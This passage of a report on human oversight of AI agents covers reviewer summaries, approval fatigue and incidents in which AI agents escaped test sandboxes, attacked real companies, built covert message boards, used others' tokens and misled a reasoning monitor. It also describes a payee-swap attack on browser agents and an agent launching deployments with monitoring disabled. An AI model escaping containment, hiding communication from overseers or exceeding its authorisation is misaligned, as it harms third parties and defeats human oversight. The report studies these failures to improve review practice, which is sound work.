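Reviewers need summaries because they cannot read everything. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study found the full record verbose and repetitive, and several valued the summaries when they returned to a task after doing something else. A summary can also include information that is hard to spot in a long transcript, such as what the agent looked for and did not find.

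A summary's content may matter as much as its length. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge whether the agent's answers on completed tasks were correct. The participants used three kinds of summary and could also consult the full record.

| Summary | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time per task |
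|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Written explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because visiting the right website is a sensible step even if the agent then misreads the page. The checklist showed participants whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family lived outside the state.

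The comparison is weak evidence that checklists are better. Each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, so the checklist tasks may have been easier to judge. Participants also spent longer on the checklist tasks.

The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary Magentic-UI display and four with an improved version that added a checklist linked to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the improved one, a difference of two judgements out of the 48 made with each display.

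The difference of two judgements arose because two people using the ordinary display rejected correct answers. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

The new display seemed to save time. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 seconds without it, though the confidence interval includes zero difference. But participants who missed an error were more confident in their judgement with the display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 without it). With so few participants, this result is also uncertain, but it is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure probably won't ask a colleague to look, as one with doubts might.

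One possible cause is that the researchers based the checklists on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement before checking it. The researchers wrote these checklists by hand, but in everyday use an AI model would have to write them and could add more mistakes.

An agent may also persuade its reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with them chose that option 86% of the time. Judging the size of this effect requires knowing how often people chose the same option without steering. The trial also concerned decisions about research, not summaries of finished work. Still, an agent that summarises its own run has a similar opportunity to influence the reviewer.

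Together, the studies give some support for using summaries to find the relevant part of a transcript, but little for using them in place of the evidence. Participants missed almost half of the wrong answers even when the evidence was one click away and they were allowed to search the web.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This shortens the chain, because the request goes directly to a person before any harm occurs. But the person also has to answer many more requests.

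Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. When an agent's requests are nearly always harmless, busy people have a reason to attend to other things, as they did with the automation in the flight simulator experiments.

The person who answers an agent's approval prompts is often the person who wants the job done. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users must pursue their own goal with the agent while judging whether its actions are safe. In a permit-to-work system, the requester and the approver are different people, but a developer who answers a prompt ten minutes before her deadline fills both roles.

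A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of reviewer fatigue, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject those 20 and approve 98%. A reviewer who rejected 20 requests at random would also approve 98%, but on average would stop fewer than one of the harmful ones. To tell these two reviewers apart, a manager would have to know which requests were harmful.

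The approval rate also depends on how often the software asks for permission. If it asks before reading every file, even an attentive person will approve almost everything. Very quick answers would be better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, though an experienced developer can safely approve a familiar command in a second.

Companies have a strong reason to reduce the number of approval prompts. Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person, according to Anthropic figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an AI reviewer that can approve routine actions in the user's place. If the reviewer handles harmless requests well, users will see fewer prompts and may read the remaining ones more carefully. But they will no longer see the requests that it wrongly treats as routine.

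Careless approvals could have a lasting effect if companies use them to train later models. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, if tired users keep approving deletions they haven't read, a model trained on their responses might learn that people are happy with such deletions.

### Approving steps and approving their result

Reviewers can consider every request carefully and still approve a harmful one. Suppose an agent asks to copy the customer table into a temporary table so that it can correct some addresses there. The afternoon reviewer approves. She also approves its next two requests, to point the website at the corrected copy and to delete the old table, which is now unused. The agent later asks the evening reviewer for permission to delete all temporary tables. He approves because it looks like routine tidying, and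 the company loses its live customer records, which were in one of those tables.

The two reviewers approved four steps that together deleted the customer records, though nobody would have approved the deletion as a single request. To catch this, the evening reviewer needed to know that the website was using the temporary table. His colleague knew, but the request the evening reviewer saw described the table only by its type.

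In a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that this gap is built into how people authorise agents. A user describes a task in ordinary language, the software requests permission for one operation at a time, and the consequences appear only in the combined outcome. An approval record might therefore contain 47 approvals and no indication of their combined effect. Huang notes that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify whether people should oversee operations or outcomes.

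OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's own use of a model that can work for days without supervision. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the sequence led to a result that people would not have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.

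When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier runs with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because OpenAI gives no counts and both built the safeguards and rated the misses. A monitor that reads the whole run could have noticed that the website depended on the temporary table, but it would still have had to explain this in an alert that the evening reviewer could understand. The method therefore closes the gap but adds another handoff, from the monitor to the reviewer.

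People can also approve the intended result before the work begins. Huang describes software tools in which the user agrees on the desired end state before the agent writes any code. In the database example, the afternoon reviewer could have required that every current customer still have a record when the job ended. Software that checked this condition before each deletion could have blocked the last one.

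This works best when people can say in advance what they want and software can test for it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies often could not say what they wanted in advance. Some changed their minds after seeing part of the result, and one wanted all the tuna recipes but decided that five of the six were probably good enough. People also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. For example, the reviewer who let the agent delete inactive accounts might never have thought to tell it to keep the unpaid invoices.

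The next reviewer also has to see the agreed result. If the afternoon reviewer writes down the condition but her colleague sees only the latest request, he will still be approving a single step.

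## What do recorded incidents with AI agents show?

Since late 2025, AI agents have caused trouble at several companies after people misunderstood one another, skipped an approval or acted late. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies themselves, which describe their agents' actions in detail but say much less about who said what to whom among their staff.

### Anthropic and Irregular

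On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test records for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. It published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

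An outside company, Irregular, built the tests. In each one, Claude had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet, and in some runs Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude got into outside companies' systems. In four of them, Claude took login details from the same company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and it used stolen credentials to get further into a security firm's systems. In the sixth, Claude broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

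Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't how often communication between the two companies failed. One wrong setting can leave internet access open for thousands of runs, and Claude may never have looked for that access in most of them.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but in the same post it also blames a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These descriptions suggest different errors. If Irregular's staff knew that the machines could reach the internet and didn't mention it, the error was an omission. If both companies thought the tests were sealed, neither had the correct information to pass on, and the error was more likely lost ownership, with each company assuming that the other had checked the connection.

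OpenAI's experience supports the second version. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI, another customer, that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from tests meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), one model had broken into a real website that happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. A fault in Irregular's test environment can explain both companies' incidents, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic can't explain OpenAI's. The lack of a careful check on the connection probably mattered more than what Irregular and Anthropic said to each other. Anthropic accepts that such a check could have exposed the problem sooner.

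The prompt then misled people much as the access log misled the evening reviewer who approved a bulk deletion. Anyone who opened one of these transcripts would first have read that there was no internet access, which gave them reason to think a real company's name was invented. Probably few people opened them. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. No one noticed the earliest of the three incidents, from April, for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either.

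### Anthropic's second explanation

At first, Anthropic described the incidents as more an operational failure than a model failure. It had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude's written reasoning often described the real systems as part of the exercise.

In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic put more weight on the models' conduct. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But it now says the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, which it calls biased reasoning. It also calls the models reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

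To test this, researchers changed the evidence available to the models and restarted them from various points in the recorded runs. Mythos 5, which had published the malicious software, did not meaningfully change its behaviour when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had carried out the four attacks on one company, had recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

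A better briefing might therefore have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. One sentence specifying this could well have prevented the attacks by Opus 4.7, since that model responded to information about authorisation. It is less clear whether a better briefing would have stopped Mythos 5. That model did stop when it had unambiguous evidence, and a plain statement that the internet was real might have counted as such evidence.

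The third model, an internal research model, had stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers restarted that run, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

Information was also lost when Anthropic first explained the incidents to the public. Claude had written that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic said that Claude believed it was. The company now says it was trying to disclose the incidents quickly and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The nurses on Danish wards made a similar mistake when they spoke of second-hand reports as if they had seen things for themselves.

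A monitor can be misled in the same way. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. It caught the other incidents. Separate monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

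Anthropic's description of the harm also changed. In July, Anthropic said Opus 4.7 had gained access to the company's database. In September, it said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The second account is probably more reliable than the first, because it is based on more work and is less flattering to Anthropic. But the company was investigating its own models, and it describes some of the evidence, which comes from the models' internal activity, as weak.

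### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The people in charge of the Irregular tests did not know that the agents had internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a test that began on 25 July 2026, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

AISI intended the agents to attack only a set of simulated networks. In its prompt, AISI named those networks and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved models from one other company. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in an AISI test.

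A prompt written for an agent can fail in the same way as a handoff between supervisors. AISI's staff left part of their intended boundary unstated, like the reviewer who said "undo it if it fails" and meant only the last change.

AISI names the missing instructions as a possible contributing cause, but these explain some of the agents' actions better than others. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services, which an agent with permission to use the internet might treat as allowed. It also used a login token that another company's agent had left exposed, and tried to get around account recovery procedures. Those actions are harder to attribute to the missing instructions, since few people given the same prompt would have thought they could use someone else's token.

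OpenAI's models seem to have done little damage. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions was a failed attempt, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system outside the test responded to it.

AISI also noticed the problem much sooner than Anthropic and Irregular noticed theirs. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. Staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after finding the problem.

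### Incidents at Meta and Amazon

Two incidents from everyday work became public through journalists. In March 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, described an internal incident report from Meta. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum. A second employee asked an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the second employee's approval. The first employee followed the advice, which was wrong. As a result, for about two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they had no permission to access.

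Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. It pointed out that a label identified the answer as coming from a bot, that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee could have checked further before acting.

If the second employee had expected to check the answer before it was posted, an unchecked draft reached the forum as finished advice. The label identified the answer's author but not whether a person had read it, and the employee who acted on it may have assumed that a colleague had. That would be a handoff error caused by an unstated assumption, though the public accounts don't establish what the employee thought.

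In its reply, Meta offers a competing explanation, that the employee trusted advice that needed checking. People also post bad advice on forums, usually without anyone's approval. Approval might not have helped, because the second employee had turned to the agent for help with the question and may not have known enough to spot a wrong answer.

The other incident happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A tool that customers use to track their costs was unavailable for about 13 hours in part of mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and that the agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. According to the newspaper, such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the agent had the same permissions as an engineer and its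 change did not require that approval.

Amazon called the outage user error. It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

Neither side describes anyone giving a colleague wrong or incomplete information, so the outage looks like a missing check rather than a handoff error. It would be both if someone had expanded the engineer's permissions without saying so, but neither side mentions that.

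Amazon and the newspaper disagree mainly about how much the agent mattered. Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer might have hesitated before typing the command, and may not know that an agent given the task could choose to delete the environment. A second approver could have stopped the deletion in either case, and Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems.

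### Early signals before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company ran an internal service from which agents could download software packages. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving messages for one another there, and some had used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, along with a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

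- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
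- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash. The next day, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By the following day, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, where they obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company the next day, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

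OpenAI says that when its staff responded to the crash in early July, the leaders responsible were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet the team in May had seen an agent using the board, and the responders in June had identified it. This is the best-documented handoff error in these incidents. The people deciding whether to restart the tests lacked a relevant fact that others in the company had, and they restarted the tests after two days.

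It was probably an omission, but it is unclear where the information got lost. The May team may have told nobody, or told someone outside incident response. The June responders may have written a report that nobody opened in July. The leaders may also have had a description of the board and not seen why it mattered. Better note-taking would help much more with a missing report than with an unread one.

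The signals were also more ambiguous at the time than they look now. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe networks, so staff could easily explain away an alert about probing. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, but adds that it is judging with hindsight and is still reviewing its procedures.

Knowing about the board might not have prevented the attack, because the responders blocked the route they knew of and the agents then used a different, undiscovered flaw. But leaders who knew that agents in separate tests were sharing methods might have waited longer before restarting, or checked whether the agents had built another board. The agents did build one, and it existed for about three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

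At Anthropic, monitors flag training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and human reviewers decide what to do about the flags. The company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Most dismissals may still have been right. Judging the reviewers would require knowing how many flags they saw and how many they wrongly rejected.

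### The run that continued for two and a half hours

OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face attack. The first such incident since then happened on 20 September 2026, during a training run. An agent was supposed to find out who had written a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in its network restrictions and used the gap to question a public chatbot.

A person began reviewing this run within 18 minutes, but it continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues divide the response to an incident into three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In this run, the third delay made up about nine-tenths of the total.

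Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports OpenAI's explanation that staff had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped, and eventually someone stopped it by hand.

Business Standard's account leaves open who was confused and whether the reviewer had the authority to stop the run. The reviewer may have assumed that the run was not dangerous enough to halt because the system had let it continue. That would be a reasonable inference if the system normally halted dangerous runs. The reviewer would then have been relying on an automatic stop that had already failed, with no one taking responsibility for stopping the run.

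Everyone may also have known that the automatic stop had failed but disagreed about whether the rules called for stopping this run. That would be a problem with the rules, and a clearer message from the monitor would not have solved it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the kill switch failed, but it was also describing OpenAI's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the failure. A failed switch explains why the run didn't stop at once, but not why people took two and a half hours to stop it by hand.

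OpenAI had prepared a safety case, an argument for why the training was safe. It rested on the assumptions that the agent could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But neither assumption covered how long it would take someone to act on the detection, which offered no protection until then.

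The incident seems to have done little harm. After a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task. OpenAI described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI stoppt erneut* (2026), this was the second time in three months that OpenAI had halted training of its strongest models.

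### Late notice to Australia

Companies can also be slow to tell the people affected. OpenAI was late to notify Australia about an incident involving the online portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. BBC News reported in 2026 that a rogue OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" an Australian government website.

A late notice could have several causes. OpenAI's staff may not yet have found the activity in their records. They may have found it but waited until they understood it. Or the people who found it may not have told the colleagues who deal with governments. Only the last would be a handoff error, and the lateness of the notice doesn't show which happened.

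Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a post quoted by Business Standard that the company had not been as fast to disclose as it would have liked. He said it was working through petabytes of logs, handling the most severe cases first, and consulting the organisations affected. This explanation fits the first two causes better than the third. But Altman was describing the company's whole review, not the Australian case, and a chief executive might not know about a message that got lost several levels below him. To settle the question, investigators would need to know when someone at OpenAI first recognised the activity and whom that person told.

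### What a few self-reported cases can show

Companies largely control which incidents the public hears about, and when. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI did not disclose the case while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, and later said it was developing a framework for disclosing such incidents.

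The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look for them. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the number of affected runs to seven.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about obvious cases. But an agent's reasoning had already misled one monitor, and Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it could have been misled in the same way and missed an incident. Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test, since Anthropic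 already knew what they looked like.

Most of the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where the companies had switched off some safeguards and told the agents to attack something. An agent that merges customer records has no such instruction, so the cases can't show how often handoff errors occur in ordinary supervision of agents. They also leave out handoffs after which nothing went wrong, as do the reports of medication errors in Australian hospitals.

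Outside investigators help, but so far they have looked mainly at the agents. METR (2026) examined the Hugging Face attack using more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Because there was so much to read, METR had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Even complete transcripts would show only what the agents did and wrote, not what the team in May told the rest of the company.

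Accident investigators usually find out much more about the people involved than public accounts of AI incidents reveal. After the Continental Express crash, the NTSB traced a mechanic's report from one colleague to the next and established where it stopped. The public accounts of AI incidents contain words such as "misunderstanding" and "confusion" where the NTSB would have given names, times and remarks, so any label for the type of handoff error in these incidents is tentative.

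One well-described case can still show that a failure is possible. Staff can leave a run going for hours after a monitor flags it within minutes. Leaders can restart tests without understanding the significance of a message board that their own responders found. These admissions are fairly credible because they make the companies look worse. Claims that excuse a company deserve more caution, which turned out to be true of Anthropic's first account of Claude's beliefs.

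A fuller account of the Irregular incidents may follow. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which will initially last eight weeks and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information. METR could ask them who was supposed to check that the tests were sealed and what Irregular had told them about the network. Irregular is conducting its own investigation, and its staff would also have to answer these questions to establish how the misunderstanding arose.

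## Which practices carry over to the review of AI agents?

Read-back works over the radio because the controller knows what she said and can hear whether the pilot repeats it correctly. A reviewer who approves an AI agent's command didn't write it and may not fully understand it, so having her repeat it would achieve little. But software can compare the command she approved with the one the agent is about to run, and it will catch even a single changed digit.

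Each of the older practices depends on conditions like these, some of which hold better than others for agents. Nearly all the evidence that the practices reduce errors comes from other fields, such as nursing. The direct evidence from AI agents mostly shows that software can carry out a step in a practice, not whether reviewers then make better decisions.

### A handoff record with a place for conditions

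A structured record helps if it has a place for the information people tend to leave out and the sender knows what to put there. I-PASS gave doctors places for this information, although its largest benefits came from a whole training programme. In agent review, software can fill in some of the record without relying on anyone's memory, but not a condition that a reviewer only said aloud.

For the database change that went wrong after six o'clock, a usable record might look like this:

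| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Correct the postcodes in the customer table | Approving reviewer |
| Limits | May edit addresses, may not delete records | Permission system, at the moment someone opens the record |
| Actions taken | Tested on 500 copied records, no live records changed | Log of the agent's commands |
| Open conditions | Do not start until tonight's backup is confirmed | Approving reviewer |
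| Owner | Afternoon reviewer, until the evening reviewer accepts | Both reviewers |

The software should read the limits from the permission system because a typed entry can go out of date, like the access log that misled the evening reviewer. As in I-PASS, a reviewer with nothing to report should have to say so, here by writing "none" under open conditions. It would also help if she noted how she knows each thing she reports, which I-PASS doesn't require.

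AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly recommends that a request for review should describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far, and that a log should record who decided and why. This covers much of the table but has no separate place for a condition attached to an earlier approval. AWS sells the products it recommends for this, and it gives no results showing that reviewers make fewer errors with them.

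Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, say they know of no commonly adopted protocol for pausing an agent, showing a person the context, recording the person's decision and resuming the work. A condition attached to an approval could therefore be lost when work moves between two tools that record approvals differently. Their prototype paused for approval and logged the decisions, which shows that software can keep such a record. But a script approved every request so that the runs could finish unattended, so the prototype doesn't show whether people would fill in the record properly or read it. The only evidence on that is still by analogy.

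### Reading back the exact action

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper about agents that use a web browser, describes an attack in which a web page shows a harmless payee while a person decides whether to approve a payment, then swaps in a different payee when the agent submits it. According to the paper, this defeats ordinary human approval outright.

To fix this, the software records the payee and amount that the person approved and compares them with the request the browser is about to send. If either differs, the software stops the payment and asks for approval again. It ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, so trivial changes don't cause another prompt.

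A review system can combine read-back with an approval that lapses if the action changes. This works if the software can identify which details matter, which is fairly easy for a payment. It is harder for a database command, because the same command can have a different effect an hour later. For example, "Delete all temporary tables" is harmless until the website starts using one of them. An approval for that command should also lapse if another program starts using one of the tables or if the number of records to be deleted changes. But each added condition means more requests for approval. If a busy table gains a record every second, an approval that depends on the exact count will lapse before anyone can use it.

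Some tools offer standing approvals, which let an agent repeat an operation without asking again. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises making each one revocable and limiting it to a specific command, resource or pattern of settings. It warns against approving every future operation of a given type. A standing approval also belongs in the handoff, because the agent may use it weeks later, when a different reviewer is on duty.

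None of this shows that the action was right in the first place. If a reviewer approves a payment to the wrong supplier, the software will pay the wrong supplier. Some banks partly address this by making the checker type in the amount without seeing the maker's figure. A reviewer could likewise write down what she expects before she sees the request, for example that the agent will delete 300 accounts and nothing else. If the software calculates that the command would delete 300 accounts and 55 invoices, it can hold the command. Nobody appears to have tested this analogy with banking on agent reviewers, and the method would take too long to use for every request.

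### Exceptions that leave a record

People will sometimes need to depart from the procedure, and they need a way to do it that the next person can see. An exception process works best when it is quicker than bypassing it and records the exception in the same step. This is easier to arrange in software than it was on an oil platform. When the afternoon reviewer gave the agent access to the live database, the permission system could have logged the change, shown it to her colleague and withdrawn the access after ten minutes, without her having to remember anything.

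An approval step works less well if there is an easier way around it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the permission settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which range from asking for approval of everything dangerous to having no approval step. Removing approvals may be sensible in a disposable copy of a system, but a colleague who takes over needs to know about the setting. Otherwise, he may see no approval requests and assume the agent is inactive.

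The agent must also be unable to grant itself an exception or edit the record. This is a realistic concern, since Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose that separate software with fixed rules check every permission change, and that only someone outside the system be able to widen the limits.

Accidents such as the one over Texas show that a missing record can do serious harm, but they aren't evidence that busy staff would use an exception route if they had one. A manager who punishes everyone who uses the route will probably get fewer records and just as many exceptions.

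### A second reviewer for irreversible actions

Second reviewers need time to look at evidence of their own. They will have that time only if the company rarely asks for them, so the company has to choose which actions need a second review.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger controls where the stakes are high or the result is hard to undo. Its examples of irreversible actions are making financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. AWS sorts actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those that must wait for approval. For the riskiest actions, it suggests a company could require more than one reviewer. Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems after its outage in China.

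The sorting can go wrong. Partnership on AI lists work in a sandboxed or test environment as reversible, but the agents in the Irregular tests were supposed to be in such an environment when they broke into real companies. Deleting a table is reversible if someone can restore it from a recent backup, but much less so if the backup is a day old. Steps that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that reading a database may be acceptable, but reading it and then sending an external message could mean that data is leaking. A company that rates each command separately would not send that pair to a second reviewer.

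Suppose two reviewers check the deletion of the inactive accounts, and both read the same AI summary, which mentions "linked records" but not the unpaid invoices. Both would miss the invoices, even if they worked separately and never spoke. Their errors are dependent because both come from the same omission, which neither could detect by reading the summary more carefully.

To restore some independence, the company has to give the second reviewer evidence that neither the agent nor his colleague selected:

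- the original approval, in the words of the person who gave it
- the exact command, with the database's own count of what it would delete
- the current state of the affected tables, which he queries himself
- the backup system's log, if the approval depends on a backup

The transcript is also useful, though it includes the agent's own reports about its work. A summary by a different AI model might leave out different things, but the reviewer would still see only what that model selected. AWS recommends storing the full context for reviewers and highlighting the key factors. The highlights would save time, but two reviewers who read only those would both miss whatever was left out, just as they would if they read the same summary.

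He should also record his decision before he sees hers. Even then, the company shouldn't expect the two reviewers' misses to be unrelated. When nurses checked medicines separately in the trial by Westbrook and others, the second nurse added only about half of the expected improvement. That trial is the closest evidence available, though it studied medicine checks rather than reviews of AI agents.

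### The missing backup condition, in numbers

In the opening example, the reviewer approved a change on the condition that the agent wait for the backup. Suppose an AI model now writes the handoff summary and omits such a condition 20% of the time. The figures here are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts combine.

If the next reviewer always looks up the original approval, he might fail to notice the missing condition 10% of the time. The failure rate is then 20% of 10%, or 2%, so 20 in 1,000 changes would go ahead without anyone confirming the backup. If he relies on the summary, his chance of missing the condition might be 55%, which the formula for high dependence gives for someone who would miss it 10% of the time when checking independently. The failure rate is then 11%, or 110 in 1,000 changes.

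Even 55% may be too optimistic. A person who reads only the summary will catch a dropped condition only if he thinks to ask about backups. If he never asks, he misses every dropped condition and the failure rate is 20%.

Now suppose the record has a separate field for the condition, which the software copies word for word so that the AI model cannot shorten it. In this example, the loss falls to 5%, and the remaining loss occurs when the field fails to transfer between two tools.

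| | He leans on the handoff (misses 55%) | He checks the original approval (misses 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition is in the AI summary (20% lost) | 11% | 2% |
| Condition has its own field (5% lost) | 2.75% | 0.5% |

With these figures, improving the check alone helps slightly more than improving the record alone, but a different guess about the new field could reverse that. The calculation also assumes that the condition is written down somewhere. If the first reviewer only said it aloud, even a careful check of the original approval won't find it.

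The company could go further and have the software block the change until the backup system reports that the backup is complete. Neither reviewer would then have to remember the condition. This works for conditions that software can test, but not for one such as "only if the finance team is happy". It would also fail if the backup system reported success for a backup that nobody could restore.

The rate of data loss would be lower than these percentages, because on many nights the backup would have finished anyway and most changes do no damage. A company could therefore lose the condition dozens of times before it noticed.

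### An AI model as the second checker

The best argument for using an AI model as the second checker is that it could read every transcript in full and compare each condition in the original approval with what the agent is about to do. People at Anthropic open only a tiny share of the flagged transcripts. A person would find this work tedious and probably do it badly after an hour. The model is also available at night, when a second human reviewer may not be.

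The main argument against using a model to check an agent is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both are versions of the same model. If the agent treats deleting linked invoices as normal tidying, the checker may do so too. Pistillo and colleagues warn of shared blind spots and also that a monitor could collude with the agent it oversees.

Text can also mislead the checker. AWS advises against relying on an AI model to rate a request's risk if the model has read the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker could write that content to make the request look harmless. It recommends treating fixed rules as the authority and the model's rating as an optional extra. Text can mislead a checker even without an attacker, as Anthropic found with the monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

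A company could reduce this problem by having the checker judge the commands and their results before it reads the agent's reasoning. The company could also use a different developer's model as the checker, although models trained on similar text may still share some errors.

An AI checker is easiest to justify when it can stop an action but can't approve one that would otherwise need a person's approval. Its false alarms waste time, but when it misses something, a person still has a chance to catch it. That chance may be smaller, since people who believed a robot had already inspected a circuit board found fewer of the remaining defects. An AI checker is harder to justify when it replaces the second person for irreversible actions, because the company would then rely on the models being independent, which it probably hasn't measured.

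### Testing reviewers with planted errors

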